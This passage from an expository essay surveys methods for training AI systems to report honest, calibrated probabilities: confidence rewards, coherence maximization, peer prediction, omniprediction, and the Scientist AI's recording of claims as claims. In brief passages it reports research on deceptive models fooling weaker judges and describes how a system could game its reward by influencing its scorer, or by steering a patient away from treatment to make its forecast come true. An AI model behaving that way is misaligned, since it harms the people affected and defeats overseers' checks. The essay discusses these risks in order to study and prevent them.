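When a question already has a known answer, developers can reward the system at once. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and a wrong guess costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the system state its confidence $q$ along with its answer, and changed the reward to

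$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

The second term is Brier's penalty, so if an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the best confidence to state is $p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p)$, which equals $p^2$. This is 0.49 for an answer with a 70 per cent chance of being correct and 0.09 for one with a 30 per cent chance, so the system does best by giving its most probable answer and stating its real confidence in it.

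Both terms are necessary. With the penalty alone, a system could give a deliberately wrong answer, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. The logarithmic score is also proper, but it doesn't work as the second term because it can still favour deliberately wrong answers. If the best available answer has a 50 per cent chance of being correct and the system states 50 per cent confidence, the expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69$, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a proper score avoids this problem if its penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough relative to them.

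The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training reward | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
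|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On similar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error with very little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while the new reward roughly halved the original error. An average gap of 21 percentage points is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the model sometimes stated high confidence in several answers that contradict one another.

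The other datasets also provide the best available evidence about questions that nobody can check, but this evidence is imperfect because all of their questions have known answers. A system's stated confidence might be honest on trivia and mathematics but not on the patient's question, where people's wishes have influenced what it learned, and tests that use only questions with known answers would not detect the difference.

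### Internal coherence maximization

Some researchers have tried to do without both outcomes and human verdicts. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that a pretrained model already has a concept of truth and only needs to be made to use it. Their method, internal coherence maximization, starts from a set of claims without labels and searches for the true-or-false labels that fit together best. The score of a set of labels $D$ is

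$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled claims}) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the pretrained model can predict the label $y_i$ of each claim $x_i$ from the other labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same arithmetic problem both labeled "true". $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
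2. Pick another claim, give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others, and repair any contradictions.
3. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then train the model on the finished labels.

The results were close to those of training on correct labels, and better than those of training on crowdworkers' labels:

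| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judging answers to questions about common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Judging solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) |

The researchers at first thought these results were too good to be true, and one of them replicated the findings with separate code. They also used the method to fit a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so they are evidence that the assistant met the company's usual standard,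 not that it was more truthful.

The method did no better than chance when the researchers wanted the model to prefer poems that mention the sun, because mentioning the sun is not part of the model's idea of a good poem. For factual questions this failure is reassuring, since an evaluator's personal preference cannot influence labels that no evaluator helps to make.

A wish that many people have expressed in writing could still influence the model's answers. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's answers and shows that maximizing it keeps those answers close to ones the pretrained model assigns high probability. If drug brochures outnumber trial reports in the pretraining text, the claims "this drug works", "most patients recover on it" and "doctors recommend it" may predict one another well even though all three are false.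 The good result on common misconceptions suggests that models can often tell truth from popular error. But those questions are widely available online, and Wen and colleagues could not rule out that they were in the models' pretraining data.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from economists' work on getting honest answers when nobody can check them. It rewards an answer for how much it helps to predict what others answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question, and another model, the expert, estimates how probable each answer is. When the expert uses participant $s$'s answer $A_s$ to predict participant $t$'s answer $A_t$, participant $s$ earns

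$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

Each participant's score combines these rewards over all pairs. The expert needs only to estimate probabilities and doesn't have to know the right answer.

Suppose two participants have each read different trials of a drug and must say whether it helps most patients. Yes and no are equally likely to be right, and each participant answers correctly with probability 0.8. If both are honest, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. When the expert hears one answer, the expert's probability that the other participant will give the same answer therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.68. A participant earns $\ln(0.68/0.5)$, or 0.31, when the answers agree and $\ln(0.32/0.5)$, or −0.45, when they differ.

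| Participant's behaviour, when the other is honest | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reports what the trials suggest | 0.07 |
| Gives an answer that tells the expert nothing | 0 |
| Always says that the drug helps | −0.07 |
| Reports the opposite of what the trials suggest | −0.21 |

Participants get the highest reward by being honest, as long as the other participant is honest. Qiu and colleagues cite a general result from Schoenebeck and Yu that if everyone starts from the same probabilities, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains if they alone depart from it. No other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. Qiu and colleagues prove that this remains approximately true when starting probabilities differ, if there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population.

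A shared falsehood also scores well whenever one participant's false answer helps the expert predict another's. Suppose the brochures for half of all drugs claim that the drug helps most patients, regardless of whether it does, and both participants repeat the brochure, so their answers always agree. After seeing one answer, an expert who knows this raises its probability for the other from 0.5 to 1, and each participant earns $\ln 2$, or 0.69, ten times the reward for reading the trials honestly. This doesn't contradict the theorem. It takes participants' beliefs as given and shows that reporting them is worthwhile, so the theorem offers no protection if they all believe the brochure.

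Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. They explain the success of weak experts by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who cannot work out the case alone has to rely on testimony, so false testimony harms the juror's predictions more and brings the witness a larger penalty.

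With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The theorems don't cover participants who coordinate their answers.

How well peer prediction worked also depended heavily on the subject. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. The researchers suspect that the method works best in the sciences because the models' starting assumptions are more alike there.

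### Who chooses the outcome and writes the check

The main objection to methods that use outcomes or automatic checks is that they move people's influence instead of removing it. An outcome doesn't depend on an evaluator's taste, but somebody decides which outcome counts. A drug's manufacturer might choose relief of symptoms after four weeks, and a health service might choose survival after five years. A system trained on either outcome can give accurate probabilities for it. The bias enters if the system answers a patient's general question, "Will this drug help?", with whichever figure its developers preferred. Naming the outcome in the answer would largely prevent this.

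People also write the checks, so their choices still affect what the system learns. Damani and colleagues counted an answer to their paragraph questions as correct only if it matched the stored answer exactly, so a right answer in different words counted as wrong. In their first study, Turtel and colleagues tried to stop gibberish by penalizing foreign-language text and rewarding good explanations, which brought a judgement of style back into a reward meant to depend only on events. In their second study, the language model that settled the questions never saw the forecasts, so its mistakes could not systematically favour persuasive ones. But the researchers discarded events that the model couldn't settle with confidence, so the forecasting system learned only from events with a clear public record.

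A system rewarded for results can also gain by influencing those results or the program that scores them. The risk of it influencing the scorer is greatest when the system is more capable than the scorer. In 2026 Qiu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models five to twenty times their size.

Even under a proper score, a system can reduce its expected penalty by influencing the events it forecasts. If a patient has a 30 per cent chance of recovery, an honest forecast has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. If the system could talk the patient out of treatment and so reduce the chance to zero, it could forecast 0 and receive no penalty. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in both studies by training only on events that had already happened, which no forecast could change. They are now exploring training on forecasts made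 while a system is in use, which would remove this protection.

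## Learning probabilities first and applying preferences afterwards

Even when a system is trained only on past events, somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Missing a case of pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is an inconvenience. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often build this difference into training by penalizing the worse mistake more heavily. They could instead train the system to give accurate probabilities and let users decide afterwards how much each mistake matters to them. Jeffrey proposed this division of labour in 1956, with a scientist rather than a trained system supplying the probabilities.

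### One probability, three decisions

Suppose a predictor gives each of three patients a 0.3 probability of benefiting from a drug. The threshold for taking the drug is $a/(a+b)$, as it was for accepting a hypothesis, where $a$ is how bad it is to take the drug without benefiting and $b$ is how bad it is to decline a drug that would have helped.

Ana has no other treatment, Ben has an alternative that is about as good, and Carla is a pilot who is not allowed to fly while taking the drug.

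| Patient | Cost of taking it in vain | Cost of missing a benefit | Threshold | Decision at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 1/(1+9) = 0.1 | Take it |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1/(1+1) = 0.5 | Decline |
| Carla | 4 | 1 | 4/(4+1) = 0.8 | Decline |

Now suppose the developers build Ana's costs into training by giving patients who benefit nine times the weight of those who don't. As with the doubled weight that turned 0.7 into 0.82, the best report is no longer the real probability. For a real probability $q$, with weights $w_1$ for benefit and $w_0$ for no benefit, it is

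$$s(q)=\frac{w_1 q}{w_1 q+w_0(1-q)},$$

which is 0.79 when $q$ is 0.3. A program that recommends the drug whenever the report reaches 0.5 will recommend it whenever the real probability reaches 0.1, which is right for Ana. But if Ben takes the 0.79 for a probability, he will take the drug, at an expected cost of 0.7 instead of 0.3. Carla will come within a percentage point of doing the same.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) shows that weighted training and a threshold applied afterwards lead to the same decisions if the weights match how bad the user considers each kind of error and the system learns equally well either way. Which method is better therefore depends partly on how training affects what the system learns.

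### Omniprediction

The true probability would serve Ana, Ben and Carla equally well, but developers have to choose from a limited class of models, and perhaps none of them can represent it. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two measurements, where the probability of the outcome is the first divided by their sum. If the outcome is benefit from the drug, Ben should take it when the first measurement is at least as large as the second, so a model trained for him could score patients by the first minus the second. Ana can't use this score. A patient with measurements of 0.10 and 0.95 and another with 0.15 and 1.00 both score −0.85, so no adjustment of the score can tell them apart, but their probabilities are 0.095 and 0.13, on either side of her threshold.

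Gopalan and colleagues therefore define a predictor that has to compete with the best specialized model for every user. Let $\ell(y,t)$ be the loss from taking action $t$ when the outcome is $y$. A predictor $f$ is an omnipredictor for a family of losses $\mathcal{L}$ and a class of models $\mathcal{H}$ if, for every loss $\ell$ in the family, there is a function $k_\ell$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,\,k_\ell(f(x))\big)\big] \;\le\; \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(y,h(x)\big)\big]+\delta.$$

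The function $k_\ell$ turns a probability into an action without using the data again. For the three patients, it is the threshold rule. The right-hand side is the loss of the best model in the class, chosen with knowledge of the user's loss function, plus a small allowance $\delta$.

Ordinary calibration is too weak for this. Suppose there are two equally large groups of patients, and a drug benefits 55 per cent of those under sixty and 5 per cent of those who are older. A predictor that gives everyone a 0.3 probability of benefiting is perfectly calibrated. Given that prediction, patients with Ben's costs all decline the drug, and their average cost is 0.30. With the crude rule "take it if you are under sixty", their average cost would be only 0.25.

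Gopalan and colleagues rely on a stricter property, multicalibration, which computer scientists developed to protect subgroups from unfair predictions. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains it as a lack of bias given both the prediction and membership in any of a large collection of overlapping groups. In the version that Gopalan and colleagues use, the predictor sorts people into buckets and gives everyone in a bucket the rate at which the outcome occurs there. It is multicalibrated if, for every bucket $i$ and every model $h$ in the class,

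$$\big|\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(h(x),\,y \mid x \text{ in bucket } i\big)\big| \le \alpha.$$

This means that among people the predictor puts in the same bucket, no model in the class can do much to tell who will benefit. The predictor that gives everyone 0.3 fails this test because the covariance between being under sixty and benefiting is $0.5\times0.55-0.5\times0.3$, or 0.125. If the predictor splits the bucket by age and reports 0.55 for people under sixty and 0.05 for everyone else, the covariance within each new bucket is zero.

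Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex losses, those for which the average of two actions never costs more than the average of their losses. Their argument, simplified, has three steps:

1. Take any competing model and one bucket. Because the loss is convex, the model would do no worse if it took its average action among the people who benefit and its average action among those who don't.
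2. Multicalibration makes these two averages nearly equal, so the model does hardly better than a single action for the whole bucket.
3. The best single action for the bucket is the one that $k_\ell$ chooses.

For costs like those in the table, the shortfall is at most $2\alpha B$, where $B$ is the larger of the user's two costs. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the shortfall compared with the best model for each user is at most 0.02 for Ben and at most 0.18 for Ana, whose costs are larger.

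The guarantee covers the models in the class and weighted sums of them, but it can fail for a model that applies a cutoff to such a sum. Gopalan and colleagues use three yes-or-no features, each independently present half the time, and an outcome that occurs exactly when an even number of them are present. No weighted sum of the features correlates with this outcome, so a predictor that always reports 0.5 is perfectly multicalibrated for weighted sums. Yet any decision based on that predictor is wrong half the time, while the rule "predict the outcome if at least two features are present" is wrong only a quarter of the time. The guarantee also fails in this example for some losses that aren't convex.

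The guarantee also holds only on average, over people like those in the training data, and only for the outcome the developers recorded. If they recorded evaluators' approval instead of patients' recovery, they could get an excellent omnipredictor of approval with no guarantee about recovery.

Early methods needed a great deal of data. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) reports that the number of examples in a 2023 method grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for training on a single loss. Halving the shortfall would take about a thousand times as many examples instead of four times. Okoroafor and colleagues replaced full calibration with a weaker condition that is still sufficient, and proved that serving a very broad family of losses then needs hardly more data than serving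 one. Developers who want a predictor for many users therefore no longer have a strong theoretical reason to worry about how much data it needs, although these results are about algorithms and don't come from tests on language models.

### How cost weights can weaken learning

A classifier has to learn which cases differ and choose how to classify them. Autor and colleagues argue that cost weights give it the right incentive to choose but can reduce its incentive to learn. In both applications they examined, weighted training backfired.

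Gans set out to find when this happens in general. He treats training as a choice of how finely to separate cases. Let $Q$ be the system's probability for a randomly chosen case. Its average must equal the overall rate of the outcome, but it can vary from case to case. Training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}[H(Q)]+C(Q).$$

$H(q)$ is the expected penalty when the probability is $q$ and the system gives the best report. Under Brier's rule it is $q(1-q)$, which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so the system lowers its expected penalty by separating likely cases from unlikely ones. $C(Q)$ represents how hard it is to learn to separate them, given limited data, limited model size and the controls that developers use to stop a model from memorizing its examples.

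The main condition is that building in preferences reduces the gain from separating cases, which means that the weighted $H$ minus the neutral $H$ is a convex function of $q$. Gans also assumes that the two trained systems are comparable, meaning that one system's predictions are a blurred version of the other's. Under these conditions, he proves that the system with built-in preferences makes the blurred predictions. More precise probabilities never hurt a user who acts on them optimally, so neutral training is at least as good for every such user, whatever their preferences. If learning required no resources, both systems would separate the cases completely and neither would have an advantage.

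His simplest example uses the penalty $q(1-q)+tq^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 for neutral training to 1 for fully built-in preferences. Raising $t$ only weakens the incentive to learn, and $t$ doesn't represent any particular user's costs. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients benefit from a drug and that the cost of learning is five times the square of the variance of $Q$. The last three columns show the average cost to patients whose costs match Ana's, Ben's and Carla's.

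| $t$ | Predictions | Ana's costs | Ben's costs | Carla's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 for 47% of patients, 0 for the rest | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 for 64% of patients, 0 for the rest | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 for everyone | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

At $t=0.5$ no prediction reaches Ben's threshold any more, so all patients like him decline the drug. Moving the threshold cannot help them, because patients who used to have different probabilities now have the same one. Carla's threshold is so high that none of the three systems changes her decision.

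The condition depends on the absolute size of the weights, not just their ratio. Weights of 1 and 0.5 on the two classes satisfy it, but weights of 2 and 1 do not, even though the ratio and the best report are the same. The larger weights raise the whole penalty relative to the cost of learning, which gives the system more reason to learn at every probability. If the weights are 4/3 and 2/3, which average 1, the condition holds only for probabilities above one third, so the theorem doesn't apply. Gans acknowledges that developers must check the condition for common weighting schemes instead of assuming it. His theorem explains how the failures that Autor and colleagues found could arise, but it doesn't establish that cost weights usually make a system learn less.

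### When building preferences in works better

Neutral training is best only if users can use probabilities well. Gans cites a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists who received well-calibrated probabilities from an AI system often overrode its confident predictions with their own less accurate judgements.

Gans models this difficulty as a price for attention. A user can ignore the system or pay a cost proportional to the information in its predictions. In the example above, patients with Ana's costs who ignore the system should all take the drug, at an average cost of 0.70. If attention costs 1 per unit of information (measured with natural logarithms), the total cost is 0.47 with the neutral system and 0.51 with the blurred system ($t=0.5$). At a price of 1.5, the blurred system is better, at 0.59 against 0.62 for the neutral one. At a price of 2, the blurred system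 is still worth using, at 0.68, but the neutral one costs 0.77, which is more than the 0.70 from ignoring it.

As Gans points out, this advantage disappears if developers can train a neutral system and simplify what users see, for example by grouping probabilities into a few levels of risk or adding a recommendation. The argument from attention therefore mainly supports designing better displays.

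Bryan and Gans (2026) find in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It* that maximising a system's overall accuracy is generally not optimal when people combine its predictions with other information. For example, if a doctor can already diagnose the easy cases, focusing a limited-capacity system's training on the hard ones might make it more useful. Developers would then be deciding where accuracy matters most, which need not distort any probability the system reports.

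Gans also treats RLHF as building preferences into a system that writes answers. If evaluators' scores match what users want, and users' wants don't change, RLHF improves the answers. It also removes the need to generate many answers to each question and select the best. But optimizing strongly for one mix of qualities leaves few answers that suit anyone who wants a different mix. When goals change or vary, he recommends keeping a broadly capable model and selecting among its answers afterwards. His proof compares RLHF with an ideal selector that always finds the best available answer, so it overstates what a real product could gain from selecting afterwards.

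### Choices that remain

People still have to make several decisions after removing preferences from the training loss. As with any training on outcomes, someone must first choose what to predict. If developers train a system to predict recovery and liver damage but not exhaustion, a patient who dreads exhaustion can't account for it when she sets her threshold, however accurate the other probabilities are.

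Somebody must also set the threshold. Ana and Carla can each set their own because each decides only about her own treatment. But a company that uses a predictor as a guardrail, to block an AI agent's actions when the probability of harm is too high, has to choose one threshold for everybody affected. If it blocks actions once the probability reaches 1 per cent, it implicitly judges one missed harm to be as bad as 99 needless refusals.

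The meaning of "harm" can matter as much as the threshold. Suppose a drug has a 40 per cent chance of causing a side effect and a 2 per cent chance of causing lasting injury. A guardrail with a 5 per cent threshold blocks a recommendation of the drug if "harm" means any side effect, but allows it if "harm" means lasting injury. The same problem arises in Gans's application to language models. He suggests training a neutral model to estimate whether an answer is acceptable, but an answer counts as acceptable if it complies with the company's policy, so whoever writes the policy determines what the model learns to predict.

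A company can at least publish these choices, as a forecaster can publish prior probabilities, whereas evaluators' wishes stay hidden in their ratings. It can also change a threshold without retraining the system. Changing the definition of harm is harder because the system then needs records of a different outcome.

### Predicting people's values

Researchers could try to avoid defining contested words by having a system predict how people would apply them. Fornasiere and colleagues want their system to model human behaviour as well as physics, and they include "Will taking this action cause harm to humans?" among the questions it should answer impartially. Whether a particular person would call an action harmful is a fact about that person. Researchers can ask her and score the prediction against her answer with a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction doesn't depend on what anyone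 hopes she will say.

This works well for a question about one person, or about a group that agrees. Suppose instead that a paper mill wants permission to release more dioxin into a river. The mill town has 1,000 residents, and 20 per cent of them would call this harmful. Another 500 people live downstream and eat the fish, and 90 per cent of them would. A perfect predictor could predict each person's judgment, but its answer to "Do most of the people affected consider this harmful?" would still depend on whom it counts and how.

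| Method of counting | Share who call it harmful |
|---|---|
| The mill town only | 20% |
| Every person equally | 43% |
| Each community equally | 55% |
| People downstream only | 90% |

All four figures are facts, and the majority changes between the second and the third. More data about the residents will not settle which figure should decide the matter. The predictor could also forecast which method the residents would prefer, but the town would have reason to prefer counting every person equally, and the people downstream to prefer counting communities equally. Somebody would then have to choose how to count those preferences. Children not yet born may also be affected, and nobody can ask them what they would prefer.

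The residents' replies also mix values with beliefs, as ratings do. Some residents may call the plan harmless because they don't mind a small risk of cancer, others because they think dioxin has a safe dose. Only the second group would change their minds if research showed that no dose is safe. A system could estimate what everyone would say if they were fully informed, but developers couldn't score the estimate because no one can observe those replies.

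A predictor is more useful here if it reports each group's view separately. Multicalibration can help because developers can include the town and the people downstream among the groups for which predictions must be accurate. An official would then see figures of 20 and 90 per cent instead of an average that describes neither community, along with the probability of additional cancers in each place. Fornasiere and colleagues describe human values as hard to specify, open to revision and "far from universally shared", and their overview gives no rule for combining conflicting views. The official would still have to decide how to weigh the jobs in one place against the illness in the other.

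## Recording claims as claims

A predictor that leaves preferences to its users still needs training data. Measured outcomes cover only a small share of the questions people ask. Most of the other evidence is what people have said, often to get something. LawZero's researchers want a system to learn from these statements without learning to repeat them. For example, they would rewrite a drug brochure as a record that the manufacturer praised its drug, and train the system to estimate whether the praise is true.

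### The Scientist AI in outline

This proposal is part of the Scientist AI, LawZero's design for a system that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In LawZero's example, the Predictor assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. An ordinary language model, by contrast, may give "works" a high probability after "This drug" just because most people who write about the drug are selling it.

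The Predictor's target is the posterior, which is what prior probabilities become after Bayes' rule updates them on a body of evidence. For a statement $y$ in a context $x$, it is

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a dataset of $n$ records. The prior covers causal models, which are programs that describe what causes what, and it favours short ones. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on what the answers bring about. An honest answer can still be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is bad.

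The system works in three stages:

1. Contextualization turns raw sources into records that separate established facts from claims.
2. Training fits the Predictor to these records, with help from a second component, the Explainer.
3. Ordinary program code, the Scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of harm too much.

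Another rule keeps the consequences of answers out of the training signal, and a safety theorem depends on this rule. Contextualization addresses the separate danger that the Predictor picks up goals and falsehoods from the text itself.

### Two kinds of record

Every record in the dataset must be of one of two kinds:

- A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
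- A communication act records that a named source said something, along with where and when. It leaves open whether the source was right.

Contextualization treats a text as a communication act unless it is clearly a factual observation. The first three examples in the table come from LawZero's researchers, and the brochure example is invented.

| Raw source | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A year of temperature readings from Zagreb | The average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 was 55.9°F | Factual observation |
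| "Hello!" | Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" | Communication act |
| "Red is the best color" | Yoshua Bengio said "Red is the best color" | Communication act |
| "Most patients recover on this drug" | The manufacturer's 2026 brochure stated that most patients recover on this drug | Communication act |

A record of who made a statement can be true even when the statement is false. For example, "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth" is true, even though the Sun does not revolve around the Earth.

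Bengio and colleagues use an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record only that the society made this claim. The claim itself remains a hypothesis, and the Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

Fornasiere and colleagues imagine the internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on this text would assert the claim, and each new copy would make the error harder to correct. In the contextualized dataset, more copies would mainly improve the Predictor's model of the people who write such things.

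A good reason for the default is that filing a claim as a fact is a much worse mistake than the reverse. If the sorter files a brochure's claim as a fact, the Predictor's target for that claim becomes exactly 1, and no later trial can lower it. A real measurement misfiled as somebody's claim still counts as evidence, only weaker.

### Truth as a latent variable

In the Scientist AI, the truth of every claim is a latent variable, meaning that it is never observed directly and must be inferred from what it helps explain. When a manufacturer says that its drug works, the dataset records that statement, and "the drug works" is one possible explanation for why the manufacturer said it.

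For any question, the Explainer proposes a few such reasons, which are statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how probable each one is. Whenever a communication act asserts a claim, Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the statement that the claim is true. Without this rule, the Predictor might only learn to forecast who says what, and would not be trained to judge whether the speakers are right.

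One can then ask the Predictor two separate questions:

- Will the manufacturer's next brochure say that the drug works?
- Does the drug work?

The Predictor could answer the first with 0.9 and the second with 0.5. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization therefore loses no information compared with ordinary training. A statement such as "the next word in this brochure is 'recover'" is true or false, so the Predictor could in principle forecast text as a language model does.

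The Explainer also helps the Predictor answer difficult questions. Suppose a laboratory's report would justify a probability of 0.89 that a drug works if the laboratory is independent, and 0.5 if the manufacturer secretly wrote the report. The Explainer proposes that the manufacturer wrote it, and the Predictor, having taken the report into account, gives this explanation a probability of one third. The probability that the drug works is then $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.5+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.89$, or 0.76. The Explainer can propose foolish or self-serving explanations without doing much damage, because only the Predictor assigns their probabilities.

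### A seller and a laboratory

The following invented example shows how modelling a speaker's goal removes its pull on the answer. A drug is equally likely to work or not. Its seller asserts that it works with probability 0.9, whether or not it does. An independent laboratory reports success with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each statement multiplies the odds that the drug works by

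$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{the drug works})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{the drug does not work})}.$$

For the seller's claim this ratio is $0.9/0.9$, or 1, so the odds stay even. For the laboratory's report it is $0.8/0.1$, or 8, so the odds become eight to one, a probability of about 0.89.

Suppose instead that the laboratory reports a failure, while 90 of the seller's 100 advertisements and posts say that the drug works. A model that imitated these 101 texts in proportion would say 89 per cent of the time that the drug works. By Bayes' rule, the laboratory's report multiplies the odds that the drug works by $0.2/0.9$, and the probability falls to 0.18. The seller's texts still have no effect on this probability, however many it publishes.

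In a simplified picture of training, the same comparison determines what the Predictor learns about the drug. If $t$ is its current probability that the drug works, the probability of seeing a statement $c$ is

$$P(c) = t\,P(c \mid \text{works}) + (1-t)\,P(c \mid \text{does not work}).$$

As $t$ rises, the statement's probability increases at a rate equal to the difference between the two conditional probabilities. This difference is 0.7 for the laboratory's favourable report and 0 for the seller's praise, so the praise provides no training signal for changing $t$.

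The Predictor has to infer each source's reliability from other records. Suppose the dataset contains trial results for 100 earlier drugs, half of which worked. The seller praised 45 of the 50 that worked and 45 of the 50 that failed, while the laboratory reported success for 40 of those that worked and 5 of those that failed. These counts give the rates in the example. Each measured outcome therefore gives evidence about both the drug and the reliability of everyone who made a claim about it.

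LawZero expects that a user could not make the system sycophantic just by writing "I believe", because the Predictor would treat the user's statement, too, as a fact about the person who made it. A patient's belief that a drug will work is weak evidence that it will, but a patient's report of an allergy is strong evidence of one, because people seldom report allergies they don't have. Consistency training requires developers to remove opinions from a prompt and leave the evidence in, whereas the Predictor would weigh both.

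### Ratings as records

Contextualization extends naturally to the ratings used in RLHF, though Bengio and colleagues don't apply it to them. A rating is something a particular person did at a particular time, and how it relates to the truth depends on that person's goals.

Return to the two answers about the drug, where A says that it will help and B says that it probably won't. Suppose that evaluators without a stake choose the accurate answer 80 per cent of the time. Evaluators who hope that the drug works choose A 90 per cent of the time when A is accurate and 70 per cent of the time when B is. Starting from even odds, one rating changes the probability that A is accurate as follows:

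| Evaluator's choice | Chance of this choice if A is accurate | Chance if B is accurate | Probability that A is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stake, chooses A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| No stake, chooses B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Hopeful, chooses A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| Hopeful, chooses B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |

When an evaluator hopes for good news, her vote for it is weak evidence, but her vote for the bad news is almost as strong as a neutral person's. An ordinary reward model would give every vote the same weight, whoever cast it.

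Developers would need to know what each evaluator hopes for and how that hope affects their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that developers can't infer this from behaviour alone. They would also need other questions on which the same evaluators gave ratings and somebody later measured the outcome. The correction would fail if the evaluators were neutral on those questions and hopeful only on the ones that nobody can check.

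### When most sources share a falsehood

The method depends on the premise that facts usually explain claims better than claims explain one another. Bengio and colleagues give three arguments for it:

- The state of the world usually causes people's beliefs, and their beliefs cause what they say. A model that leaves out the first step should predict their statements less well.
- One fact about a chemical compound can explain statements by many people in many settings, whereas a model without the fact has to account for each setting separately.
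- Facts constrain one another. Two people can contradict each other and both statements will have occurred, but what they said can't both be true.

A widely shared falsehood is a hard test of this premise. Suppose a thousand articles say that a drug helps most patients. The authors may have noticed that it does, or they may all have copied one outdated review that was wrong. Both explanations are short, and both predict the articles equally well. If the second takes three more bits to write down, and each additional bit halves an explanation's prior probability, the first starts out eight times as likely. The Predictor would then give the claim a probability of 0.89, even if the drug doesn't help most patients.

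Independent measurements can correct this. At the laboratory's rates given above, one report of failure lowers the probability to 0.64, and a second from another laboratory lowers it to 0.28. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of articles, so ten thousand copies of the review would be no harder to overcome than one. But until somebody runs a trial, a preference for compact explanations may favour the falsehood.

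Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor doesn't have to accept a scientific consensus, because it treats published theories as hypotheses and weighs them by how well they fit direct observations. This is a good answer when there are many observations, as there are against a flat Earth, but there may be none for a neglected drug.

### Whether factual wording keeps its meaning

Outside mathematics and science, almost every record would be a communication act, but users would ask questions in factual wording. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that this wording keeps its meaning on subjects where the Predictor has seen few or no established facts.

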